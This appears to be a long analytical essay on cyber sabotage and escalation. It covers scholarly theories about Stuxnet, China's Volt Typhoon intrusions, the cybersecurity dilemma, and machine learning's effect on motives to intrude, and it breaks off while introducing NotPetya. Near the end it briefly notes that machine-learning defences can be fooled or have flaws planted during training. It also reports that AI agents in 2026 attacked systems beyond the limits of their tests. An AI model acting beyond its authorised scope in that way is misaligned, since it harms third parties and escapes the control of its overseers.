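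Broken machines alone can't account for the longer estimates. If a fifth of a plant stands idle for a year and nothing else changes, the plant loses a fifth of a year's output, or about ten weeks. To lose 18 months of output, the same fifth would have to stand idle for seven and a half years. Most of an 18-month delay would have to come from other causes, such as engineers shutting down healthy machines as a precaution, time they spent hunting for faults, or an expansion that would otherwise have gone faster. These causes are plausible, but nobody can observe an expansion that did not happen, and the official estimate came from the administration that had run the operation.

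In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2013) used the case to test what he called the Cyber Revolution thesis, which holds that the internet favours weak states over strong ones, that attack is getting easier and defence harder, and that anonymity undermines deterrence. He found that Stuxnet supported the opposite view. Turning code into a weapon was so complicated that attack was harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally assumed. The operation gave a stronger state a marginal gain over a weaker one.

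Lindsay also argued that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact. A state that could bomb a programme without fear of the consequences would have less use for expensive, uncertain sabotage. On this view, both sides' fear of a larger war made Stuxnet appealing and helped keep the conflict limited.

*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Slayton, 2017) qualifies this a little with a cost-benefit analysis of the operation. Slayton agrees that an attacker's advantage shrinks when the target is physical equipment, and that a lot depends on each organisation's capability. But she insists on counting the value each side places on the result as well as its cost. A government that badly wanted an extra year might consider even a clumsy, expensive operation worthwhile.

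### Rovner's intelligence contest

In *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, Rovner (2019) observes that officials and scholars discuss cyberspace in the language of military strategy, although most of what states do there has little to do with force. He developed his theory after a year as a scholar-in-residence at the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command.

A military contest, in his account, is a test of physical power. States often show their strength in peacetime to deter rivals. If they fight, a lasting victory requires both sides to understand who is stronger once the shooting stops. An intelligence contest is a struggle for an information advantage, and a state does well in it by keeping its rival in the dark. It has five elements:

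- Rivals try to collect more and better information about each other than the other side has.
- They try to use it to improve their position, as China has done with stolen designs for military technology, though with mixed results.
- They secretly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances. Rovner's example is Russian interference around the American election of 2016.
- They disable each other's capabilities through sabotage. Here he cites Natanz, the attack on Saudi Aramco, and reported American interest in disrupting North Korean missiles before launch.
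- They pre-position assets for collecting intelligence in case of war.

These contests rarely end, because nothing in them settles who has won. Rovner imagines an observer who can see everything that two rival services have collected. The observer could count the secrets but not name a winner, since a service may misunderstand what it has stolen, or its government may ignore it. States that are unsure what they want also have a reason to continue, because better information gives them time to decide. Soldiers, by contrast, eventually have to end the bloodshed.

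He thinks such contests seldom lead to war, partly because a threat to use violence over espionage is hard to believe. That probably explains why small states have spied on large ones for centuries. Victims of cyber operations have also been surprisingly tolerant, and rivals may put up with each other's covert action as a safer substitute for fighting. Over time they can develop tacit rules. American and Soviet intelligence officers, for example, expected aggressive methods from each other but left family members alone.

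In *Policy Roundtable* (Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, 2020), a set of essays on whether cyber conflict is an intelligence contest, Rovner writes that aggressive spying and sabotage can prolong hostility as well as relieve it. He also suspects that great powers have so far stopped at preparing to sabotage each other's infrastructure because going further would bring new dangers. *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (Rovner, 2020) makes an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure, which ordinary deterrence can work against. These attacks threaten serious harm to civilians, so a threat of ferocious retaliation is credible.

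### Where Stuxnet fits the theory

Much of the Stuxnet case fits Rovner's account. The operation depended on deceiving the people who ran the plant, and its results are still in dispute. It did not end the rivalry, and neither side went to war over it. Rovner also argues that sabotage can work by adding to the everyday friction that slows any bureaucracy, and that an attacker may not need to break anything if the staff become frustrated and start blaming one another. That would explain how the delay at Natanz could be longer than one would expect from the number of broken centrifuges.

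Stuxnet's destruction of centrifuges seems harder to count as part of an intelligence contest if such a contest is about information. Rovner also defines sabotage somewhat inconsistently. In 2019 he wrote of disabling a rival's capabilities, which would include centrifuges, but in the roundtable he wrote of disabling its *intelligence* capabilities, which would exclude them, although he still listed Natanz as an example a few pages later. The broader definition accommodates Stuxnet but makes the theory less informative, because almost any secret attack would then count as part of an intelligence contest, including one that the victim would treat as an act of war.

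The broad wording can be defended. Intelligence services were sabotaging things long before computers existed, and *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) argues that sabotage may involve force without being an act of war. Lindsay's essay in the roundtable defines intelligence by its method of getting the target to act unwittingly against its own interests. The operators at Natanz did this when they trusted their instruments and kept the centrifuges running. But operations that share this method can still differ in how dangerous they are, because a victim may respond very differently to discovering a wrecked plant than to discovering stolen files, even if the deception was similar.

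Lindsay (2025), in *Age of Deception*, discusses Stuxnet in a chapter on secret diplomacy. In a review of the book, *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, Healey (2026) explains that Lindsay had earlier treated the case as cyberwarfare and now sees it as a third option between war and doing nothing. On this account, the United States used the operation to dissuade Israel from starting a preventive war and to encourage Iran to negotiate.

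Healey, a former White House cyber official, finds the new reading of Stuxnet persuasive but objects to building a theory of all cybersecurity on it. He argues that Stuxnet was an unusually careful operation against a single target, whereas most attackers depend on quantity, and that the computer worms of the early 2000s, for example, did enormous damage with little deception. His objection matters less here, because sabotaging a well-guarded strategic programme is closer to Stuxnet than to ordinary cybercrime.

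The secret diplomacy went on mainly between allies. Washington could show Israel that sabotage was working, or at least that it was worth waiting for. Iran was not supposed to notice the sabotage, so it could not have felt any pressure to give way while the operation stayed hidden. The threat that left something to chance was an Israeli air strike, which the United States did not control and which might have drawn it into a war. Stuxnet was an attempt to make that strike less likely, and in that respect it resembled the cyberattack of June 2019.

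### Cyber persistence and other objections

The main rival to Rovner's theory comes from Richard Harknett and Michael Fischerkeller, who doubts that quiet times are a guide to crises. With Emily Goldman, they developed it into a book, *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). The book argues that because networks connect everyone to everyone else, states are in constant contact with their rivals, and any of them may find a weakness at any moment. But the network as a whole is resilient, so a state can exploit these weaknesses without bringing it down. On this view, a state that waits to be attacked will fall behind, so it should keep seizing the initiative.

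Fischerkeller and Harknett call the typical move in this competition a cyber fait accompli. A state takes a limited gain at its rival's expense and keeps it because the rival doesn't notice or is unable or unwilling to respond. One such gain may not matter much, but a long campaign of them can shift the balance of power. Their best example is North Korea, which according to a United Nations panel raised an estimated $2 billion for its weapons programmes by stealing from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. North Korea didn't have to threaten anyone to do this, and Fischerkeller and Harknett think scholars such as Rovner and Lindsay underrate such activity because they assume that only coercion can have strategic effects.

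Part of this describes Stuxnet well. Iran at first did not know about the damage and later did not respond in force. But North Korea kept the money, whereas the makers of Stuxnet gained only a delay, which ended as Iran replaced its machines. The theory's starting point, constant contact, also fits badly. Fischerkeller and Harknett say that this contact falls away when a state cuts its systems off from the network, and Natanz kept its control systems off the Internet. The attackers reached them through a long, specially designed intelligence operation. Rovner's theory seems to fit this one case better, while persistence theory fits mass theft better.

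Michael Warner, a historian at Cyber Command, raises two other objections in the roundtable. He argues that intelligence always serves some other purpose, such as war, diplomacy or internal security, so calling something an intelligence contest doesn't explain what the contest is for. He also argues that secrecy has always kept intelligence work small, and that operations reaching millions of people are a different kind of activity. The second objection barely applies to Stuxnet, which was small and closely tailored. The first is stronger, because the operation can't be understood without the policy it served, which was to keep Iran from getting a bomb and Israel from going to war over it.

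Lindsay replies to Warner's point about scale that greater scale changes how often states use deception but not how deception works. He suspects that Cyber Command prefers to describe its work in military terms because this helps it win money and independence. That may be true, but a selfish motive would not make the description wrong.

Nina Kollars, of the Naval War College, criticizes the debate for giving too much weight to states. Private companies and individuals own, watch and break into most of the systems involved. Stuxnet supports her on one important point, since private researchers did much to expose the secret operation. Even if two governments tacitly agree to keep quiet about sabotage, others may still reveal it.

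Rovner anticipated some of these criticisms in his essay. He grants that the private sector runs most of cyberspace and that states cannot compete there without it. He also accepts that secrecy and deception matter in war and diplomacy, but says an intelligence contest differs because controlling secret information is central to it. He thinks the closest thing to an intelligence contest is "adversarial diplomacy", in which a state hides some things and reveals others to change what its rival does. That description fits Lindsay's later reading of Stuxnet better than Rovner's five elements do.

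Rovner also doubts that anyone can say when a series of small losses becomes intolerable to a rival, which is a fair challenge to the persistence theorists. Chesney and Smeets later extended the debate in an edited volume, *Deter, Disrupt, or Deceive* (2023), but did not settle it.

The two theories agree on what matters most for brinkmanship. Rovner thinks cyber operations have little coercive value, and Fischerkeller and Harknett explicitly offer the fait accompli as an alternative to brinkmanship. Both theories expect states to keep most of their cyber activity below the level of armed conflict. But Fischerkeller and Harknett base this expectation on operations between states that were not already fighting, and Iran later fought both Israel and the United States.

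### From sabotage to bombing

Covert attacks continued after 2010. They included bombings and the killing of several nuclear scientists, which press reports attributed to Israel. In a talk at the Hertie School, Lindsay described Stuxnet as one part of two decades of such campaigns. In 2015 Iran accepted a deal that capped its enrichment at 3.67 percent. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded its limits.

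Later sabotage may have made things worse. In April 2021 another attack, again widely attributed to Israel, damaged Natanz. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent needed for a weapon, and presented this as a response to the attack. A Cato Institute analysis from Trump's first term had warned that covert action would spur the programme more than hinder it. Iran had other reasons to enrich further, including to gain leverage in the talks then under way, so the attack may only have given it an opportunity.

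By October 2023 Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) examines how Iran tried to use this capability during the regional war that followed the Hamas attack on Israel. Iranian officials had usually played down any interest in nuclear weapons, but they now warned that they might build them if Israel crossed certain lines. At first, these warnings seem to have discouraged a stronger American response to attacks by Iran's proxies. During 2024, as the limits of those proxies and of Iran's missiles became clear, Iran's leaders came to see the nuclear programme as something they had to protect.

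The article draws on work by the political scientist Tristan Volpe to explain the difficulty. A state very close to a bomb can easily convince others that it might build one, but struggles to convince them that it won't if they leave it alone. So its rivals have a reason to strike before it finishes. The article concludes that Iran's programme invited attack instead of deterring it.

Israel started bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in during the next twelve days. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان*, the campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. About 17 months later, the agency still did not know exactly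 where the plant was.

A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* recounts that its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The same report says that in October the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported in November that negotiations over the programme had never got going.

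The bombing has not clearly ended Iran's nuclear program either. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. They have since lost track of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and in September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Bombing did far more damage than Stuxnet but left outsiders knowing much less about what remained. The second war is consistent with the Washington Institute's earlier argument, in a paper on a possible strike, that a preventive attack would probably begin a long campaign of further strikes and covert action.

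### Whether sabotage replaced force or postponed it

If replacing force means removing the reason for it, Stuxnet failed. Iran rebuilt, came closer to a bomb than before, and suffered the attack the operation had supposedly made unnecessary. It is harder to say whether Stuxnet delayed an Israeli strike around 2010.

The evidence that Stuxnet held Israel back is mostly about intentions. Sanger's sources said that American officials wanted to restrain Israel, and Lindsay accepts that they succeeded. But Israel had other reasons to wait. Washington opposed a strike, some of Israel's own security chiefs thought it a mistake, and the targets were hard to destroy. If these reasons would have been enough without Stuxnet, the sabotage had little effect on Israel's decision. To judge that effect, outsiders would need to know what Israeli ministers believed about the sabotage when they decided not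 to attack, and whether it changed any of their minds.

The timing supports the limited claim that sabotage may have helped as a stopgap until negotiations could take over. Public alarm about an Israeli strike was still high in 2012, when Stuxnet's delay would have been running out even by a generous estimate. Israel did not attack then either, and by late 2013 Iran had agreed to an interim deal. Sabotage may also have helped bring Iran to the table, as Lindsay suggests, but the severe economic sanctions in force at the time are at least as good an explanation.

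A two-year delay would account for only a small part of the fifteen years between the discovery of Stuxnet and the bombing of 2025. Diplomacy, mutual fear of a wider war and Iran's own decision to stop short of a weapon must account for much of the rest. Anyone who says that sabotage merely postponed the war is also assuming that the war was coming anyway. The 2025 attack followed the collapse of the nuclear deal, a regional war that weakened Iran's other defences, and a growing stock of highly enriched uranium, and nobody could have predicted that combination in 2010. If the deal had survived, the same two-year delay might now be seen as having prevented a war.

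## Intrusions that look like preparations for attack: Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers whom the United States and its allies link to the Chinese state. The group has spent years getting into the networks of American power, water, transport and communications companies, apparently so that it could disrupt them if a war broke out. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges before anyone in Iran knew there was an intruder, whereas American officials have found Volt Typhoon's intrusions and nobody has publicly reported any damage so far. Discovering access like this might make a rival more cautious, or it might provoke the rival into acting first.

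### What the group entered

In May 2023 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published a joint warning about Volt Typhoon. According to TRT World's *US, allies, Microsoft allege attacks by China-backed cyber actor*, Microsoft said the hackers had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted infrastructure on Guam, a Pacific island with important American bases. Microsoft judged "with moderate confidence" that they were developing the means to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

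In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a fuller account, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partners in the same four allied countries. The American agencies confirmed intrusions at several organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in outlying territories including Guam. Some victims were small, poorly secured organisations that served larger ones or important places. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years, so they had arrived by early 2019, more than two years before the starting date Microsoft gave.

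### Why officials ruled out ordinary spying

The agencies said with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning itself to disrupt physical services. They based this judgment on the group's choice of targets and on how the hackers behaved once inside.

A small water company has few secrets that a foreign government would want. After getting in, the hackers explored the network, stole passwords and then did little else. Private investigators likewise saw them take no other data. The hackers returned to the same organisations over several years to check that their access still worked. In one network they probably stole the password database from three central servers over four years. In some cases they could reach the systems that run physical equipment, and in one they had entered a control system and could have moved to a second.

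The silence alone would be weak evidence, because a spy might also keep a foothold in reserve. The interest in control systems is harder to explain as spying. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) suggested that an intruder in such a system is more likely to be preparing an attack than gathering intelligence, though they warned of exceptions. An intrusion into an AI company's network would offer no such clue, because the intruder could be there either to steal secrets or to disable machines.

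But even if the agencies are right that the hackers wanted the option of an attack, they can't know when Beijing would order one, and they may have no idea what would make it do so. Armed forces prepare for wars they hope to avoid, and a foothold kept for a war over Taiwan may never be used.

### What researchers found by late 2026

In December 2023 the FBI disrupted the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked routers that the group used to disguise its traffic. CISA also removed the hackers from some victims' systems, and said in a statement published by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) that its teams had "found and eradicated" intrusions.

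The group already had a replacement. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, described a second covert network that it called Silent Train. The hackers had started building it before the takedown and used it more afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that they had used it to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the victims included Energy Department facilities and utilities. Michael Horka, who led the research, told NPR that the targets also included water, rail and aviation (McLaughlin, 2026,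 *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*).

The new findings complicate the distinction the agencies drew in 2024, because Silent Train's operators used it both to take data and to keep access. Most of its targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, according to a summary of the coverage in The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Any intelligence service would want to enter such places. Lumen still saw preparation for disruption, because the targets clustered in Hawaii, California and Texas, which suggested an interest in networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. Horka cautioned that his team had not seen everything the group does. The simplest reading is that the group both spies and prepares attacks, and that outsiders can't cleanly separate the two.

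### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China has consistently denied responsibility. In early February 2024 a government spokesman called the American accusations groundless and the United States the "biggest perpetrator" of cyberattacks (Business Today, 2024). He also said US Cyber Command had openly declared other countries' critical infrastructure a legitimate target. Chinese officials had also told American officials that a criminal group was behind the campaign, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

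In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had come close to admitting responsibility for Volt Typhoon at a private half-day meeting with members of the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva in December 2024. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) identifies the speaker as Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, who indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military backing of Taiwan. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the report's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but a former American official said that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

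Many outlets carried this story, but they were all repeating one newspaper article that relied on anonymous sources, and no transcript is public. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the story in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025), where a spokesman called it "complete disinformation". The denial doesn't settle much, because a ministry that had sent a deliberately deniable warning would deny it too. In the same answer, the spokesman complained about cyber cooperation between the American military and Taiwan, and urged Washington to act responsibly "so as to avoid miscalculation". So it is believable that a Chinese official connected cyber operations and Taiwan in Geneva. Whether he meant to admit anything is a matter of interpretation, and at least some of the Americans in the room apparently weren't convinced that he did.

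### Hidden access as a threat

China had tried to hide the intrusions, but if the delegation understood Wang correctly, it used them as a warning after the United States found them. According to SecurityWeek, American officials concluded that the attacks were meant to scare the United States away from involvement over Taiwan. In Schelling's terms, this would be a deterrent threat, not a compellent one.

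A state making a threat with a cyber foothold would normally have to give it up to prove that it exists. American investigators discovered the Volt Typhoon intrusions themselves, so China did not have to reveal anything, and an ambiguous remark was enough to suggest what the intrusions were for.

The threat also survived discovery. Defenders remove the intruders they find, but Volt Typhoon had many footholds, and defenders could miss some. Suppose a state has entered 20 utilities and the defenders have a 90 percent chance of finding each intrusion. If the searches are independent, the defenders will find all 20 only about 12 percent of the time. In practice, finding one intrusion helps investigators recognise others, so their real chances are better, but they still can't prove to a president that nothing remains. Volt Typhoon also had a second covert network ready before it lost the first,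 which suggests that it can get back in. The target fears this ability to return, which the intruder keeps even after losing a particular foothold.

China probably did not plan it this way. The hackers worked hard to stay hidden, and Silent Train was stealthier than what came before. A state that mainly wanted to frighten its rival would have had reason to let the rival notice sooner. More likely, the access was meant for use in a war, and Chinese officials took what advantage they could of its discovery.

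The intrusions aren't yet brinkmanship either, because Beijing would decide whether to attack. Both countries would suffer if China carried out such an attack during a war over Taiwan, since the United States would retaliate, and Washington certainly knows about the danger. But a threat that leaves something to chance needs a danger that the threatener doesn't fully control. The only obvious one here is that Americans might discover new intrusions in the middle of a crisis and react in a way that nobody in Beijing expected.

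### The cybersecurity dilemma

Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict at Georgetown University, explained how two governments could get into that position in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). In the older idea of a security dilemma, a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour becomes afraid and arms too, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. Buchanan argued that intrusions into computer networks have the same effect.

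States pre-position, or break into important networks in advance, because they can rarely get in quickly enough once a crisis has begun. Iranian hackers spent months inside the networks of Saudi Aramco and the Sands casino company before attacking them. A 2015 book by Chinese military researchers, which Buchanan and Cunningham quote, advises that a cyberattack with significant effects is one for which "ample preparations have already been made". So a cautious government will intrude in peacetime, even if it has no plan to attack.

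States also break into foreign networks to protect their own. Analysts who have seen what tools a rival is building can recognise those tools when the rival uses them. When Russian hackers got into unclassified American networks in 1998 and 1999, in what became known as Moonlight Maze, the United States responded by hacking into Russian computers to find out more. General Nakasone and his adviser Michael Sulmeyer later defended a more aggressive American policy as a way "to prevent toeholds from turning into beachheads".

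A government that finds such an intruder can't easily tell why it is there, and the intruder's purpose can change without any outward sign. There is some evidence that the hackers who caused the Ukrainian blackout of 2015 had come in to spy and only later decided to attack. China's Academy of Military Science wrote in 2013 that turning surveillance into an attack might take no more than pressing a key.

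So the victim assumes the worst and intrudes on its rival's networks in turn. In 2018 American officials reported Russian malware in American infrastructure, and in June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States was making more aggressive preparations against the Russian power grid. In October 2025 China accused the NSA of hacking its National Time Service Center, which provides timing services to power, transport, finance and defence. The ministry that made the accusation claimed to have evidence but did not publish it (Fortune, 2025). If the accusation is true, the Americans had entered a network that Chinese officials could reasonably regard as critical infrastructure, much as Americans regard their water companies.

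Volt Typhoon fits the first and last steps better than the middle one. American officials think the intrusions are meant to give China the ability to do serious harm, not to defend itself, and they may be right. The dilemma still matters because the United States wants the same ability, and each government can call its own preparations a precaution and the other's a threat. In 2012 President Obama signed a classified directive, leaked by Edward Snowden the following year, that told agencies to identify foreign targets and to "establish and maintain" the means of attacking them.

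### Why the usual remedies work poorly

Robert Jervis argued in his classic 1978 analysis that the security dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state that fortifies its border protects itself without threatening anyone, and its neighbour can see this, but no form of cyber intrusion is visibly defensive.

A state can also reassure a rival by visibly giving up a military advantage, such as by pulling its tanks back from the frontier. But an intruder that wanted to show it had withdrawn from a power company's network would have to reveal that it had been there, and the defenders could then block that route for good. They would also wonder whether the intruder had kept other footholds. A promise to use the access only for spying would be no more reassuring, because the intruder could use the same access for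 an attack the next day.

Arms control relies on counting and inspection, which are both hard to apply to footholds in foreign networks. The footholds are valuable because they are secret, so nobody can count them. To confirm that a government had no unauthorised access abroad, inspectors would need to see its most sensitive intelligence systems, and no government would agree to that.

A few remedies might still help. A state can improve the security of its own networks without entering anyone else's, and any intrusion this prevents cannot cause alarm later. Two governments can also agree to leave certain systems alone. Chinese scholars have endorsed proposals for China and the United States to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks. Neither side could verify such an agreement, but a government that found an intruder in those networks would no longer have to wonder whether this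 was normal spying.

### How a discovery could escalate a crisis

Buchanan extended the argument with Fiona Cunningham in a 2020 study of a possible crisis between the United States and China. They examine what American military planners call operational preparation of the environment, roughly pre-positioning and the reconnaissance that goes with it. They use "crisis" in the same narrow sense as Fischerkeller.

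In their scenario the intrusion takes place long before the trouble starts. Then, say, two military aircraft collide. Both governments expect espionage and attacks, so they search their networks harder and are more likely to find something. In quieter times they would trace the intruder, remove it and clean the system before deciding on anything else. Now their leaders may feel they cannot wait. Buchanan and Cunningham describe four possible outcomes:

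- The leaders regard the intrusion as a serious threat and use force because of it. This is inadvertent escalation.
- They could live with the intrusion, but they have other reasons to fight, and the discovery adds to them. This is deliberate escalation.
- They expect that any attack would do little harm, and do not use force.
- They take the threat seriously but hold back because the dispute isn't worth a war, or because they would lose one.

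Only the first outcome would supply an element of chance. Buchanan and Cunningham give four reasons why leaders might take that course. They may fear that their forces will soon stop working properly and prefer to act before that happens. They may see the intrusion as confirmation of hostile plans they already suspect because of the crisis. Surprise may make them angry, and Rose McDermott's research connects anger with greater willingness to take risks. And the technicians who defend military networks, who know that such intrusions are routine, may not be present when leaders decide.

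Some of this has happened in a milder form. In February 1998 hackers broke into American military logistics and communications networks while Washington was considering air strikes on Iraq. The general in charge of information operations feared that the breach could delay a deployment, and several parts of the government prepared a response. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. During Moonlight Maze the deputy secretary of defence told congressional committees that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war", although the Russians were collecting intelligence.

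Obama's 2012 directive recognised the danger by requiring the president's approval for any cyber operation, including spying, that was reasonably likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 the Trump administration gave military commanders more freedom, and Cyber Command said it was confident it could manage the risk. In China, Xi Jinping worried in a 2016 speech that a hidden intruder could sit in a network for years and become active at any moment, and Chinese military authors accept that spying and attack look alike. Yet the Academy of Military Science wrote in 2013 that the chance of cyber reconnaissance causing a crisis or a war "is not high", and Buchanan and Cunningham found no sign that the Chinese military had procedures for managing that risk. In 2020 the United States and China also had no crisis channel dedicated to cyber incidents, although the United States and Russia did.

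Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that the danger is real but that nobody can yet say how large it is. They admit that their evidence also fits the view that neither government is very worried because there is little to worry about. This seems to be the study's main weakness. They treat the silence of Chinese authors as a probable sign of inattention, but the texts are few, mostly date from 2013 to 2017, and come from a military that does not officially admit to having offensive cyber forces. Such a military might well keep its procedures for avoiding accidents out of published books. The evidence about the United States is firmer, and the alarm there in 1998 faded once investigators had time to find out who was responsible.

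### Discoveries that led to no fighting

A fairly long record counts against this scenario. Neither Moonlight Maze nor a Russian break-in at the Pentagon in 2015 led to a military response. Snowden's leaks gave Chinese experts plenty of evidence that the United States had penetrated Chinese networks, and China is not known to have answered with force. When China accused the NSA of hacking the time centre, it said it had helped the centre remove the danger.

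Volt Typhoon is the most telling of these cases because the United States believed the intruders were preparing to hurt its civilians. In a statement quoted by The Record, FBI Director Christopher Wray described them as "pre-positioning to cause real-world harm to American citizens and communities". Relations were also poor at the time of the May 2023 disclosure, which came a few months after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and less than a year after China held military exercises around Taiwan. Even so, Washington responded by publishing warnings, removing the hackers and taking down the router network.

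It has treated later discoveries the same way. In April 2026 American and British agencies issued guidance on the covert networks that Volt Typhoon and similar groups use (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory*). In August prosecutors seized three internet domains from another Chinese group, which had targeted the Federal Reserve and several government departments, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. In October the agencies named a Chinese company that they accuse of helping the hackers. Their advice was on updating software, but a CISA official, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*, said that hackers tied to Beijing hoped to disrupt critical functions "at a future time of their choosing".

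This record would not include any secret American response. When the Geneva story broke, a Chinese journalist who asked the Foreign Ministry about it mentioned that Trump administration officials were promising more aggressive cyber strikes on China. If those strikes took place, the last step of Buchanan's dilemma occurred even though everything visible stayed calm.

The bigger limitation is that none of these discoveries came during a military crisis between the countries involved, which is the same limitation Fischerkeller found in the data on cyber disputes. Buchanan and Cunningham add that China's past restraint may have owed a lot to its military weakness, which has been shrinking. So the record might stop being a good guide even if the technology stayed the same.

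### Relief in calm periods, pressure in a crisis

Jason Healey and Robert Jervis proposed a way to reconcile the two bodies of evidence in a 2020 article on what they called the "escalation inversion". In relatively calm periods, cyber operations may relieve pressure because they let governments compete and retaliate without killing anyone. In a crisis, the same capabilities may add to the pressure.

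The victim's inability to read its rival's intentions helps explain why the effect might reverse. Finding an intrusion gives the victim almost no new information about the rival's plans, so the victim relies on what it already believed. A government that put the chance of an attack that month at 2 percent will still put it at about 2 percent, and will have technicians deal with the intrusion. One that already feared a 40 percent chance will still fear an attack, and will now know that the enemy is inside its networks.

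Pre-positioning also makes periods of calm and periods of tension hard to separate. An operation like the one against Iran in June 2019 is a single event, but footholds accumulate during calm years, when they seem tolerable, and the intruders can't easily remove them all when tension rises. The think tank Interface accepts in *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) that cyber operations mostly serve as "pressure relief", but it makes an exception for access planted in civilian infrastructure for later disruption. It calls this a dangerous escalation and thinks the victim should respond firmly, even in peacetime.

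Healey and Jervis's account is attractive but hard to test. The American cyberattack on Iran during the June 2019 crisis does not seem to have made the crisis worse, though Iran was much the weaker side. Defenders of the account could say that the crisis was not severe enough, and without an independent measure of severity, they could make the theory fit almost any result. The theory would be hard to defend if two evenly matched powers close to war found each other's hackers in their military networks and kept negotiating as before.

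If the theory is right, using intrusions as brinkmanship faces the difficulties that follow from both Lonergan's and Fischerkeller's accounts. The danger is too small in calm periods, and in a crisis the intruder can't adjust it, because it depends on what the other side happens to find and when.

### Machine learning and the motive to intrude early

The motive to intrude early may grow stronger once states defend their networks with machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this argument in a study but calls its forecast speculative.

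Carefully chosen inputs can fool a machine learning system, and developers cannot simply patch this weakness as they would an ordinary software bug. To exploit it reliably, an attacker has to know how that particular system fails. If the system is not public, the attacker may need deep access to it during development, long before any attack, either to study its flaws or to plant one.

Defenders face similar pressure. Researchers have found that adapting a system to resist one kind of deception tends to leave it open to another, so a defender cannot prepare for every kind at once. A defender would therefore benefit greatly from knowing which deception the rival plans to use, and breaking into the rival's network may be the surest way to find out. CSET expects the target of such an intrusion to be more alarmed than it would be today, whatever the motive, because what the intruder learns could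 defeat the target's defences everywhere.

The argument depends on the defenders' systems being well protected and on attackers needing inside knowledge to beat them. But AI tools could plausibly let attackers find a way into a network in hours. A state could then wait until it needed access, and would have less reason to spend five years inside a water company. The tools might weaken the motive to break into easy targets early and strengthen it for the best-defended ones. CSET itself advises the United States to be cautious in its offensive operations and to explain its intentions to adversaries, although such explanations are what intruders have found hardest to make believable. If attackers do look for flaws while a system is still in training, the companies that train it become targets in peacetime, before anyone has decided which networks it will defend.

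## Operations that spread beyond their targets: NotPetya and the AI agents of 2026

The Volt Typhoon intrusions lacked an element of chance because Beijing would decide whether to use them. An operation that its makers can't control might supply that element. The best-known example is NotPetya, malicious code that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in June 2017 and that went on to cripple companies around the world. AI agents, models that work towards a goal over many steps with little supervision, may become another source of chance. During 2026, such agents repeatedly attacked systems outside the limits of their tests.

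### How an attack on Ukraine went round the world

The attackers delivered NotPetya through an update to a tax program that many businesses in Ukraine used. The code displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because its makers had built it to destroy data. It struck on 27 June, the day before a national holiday, and disabled banks, ministries and transport systems. A Ukrainian minister later estimated that it had wiped a tenth of the country's computers.

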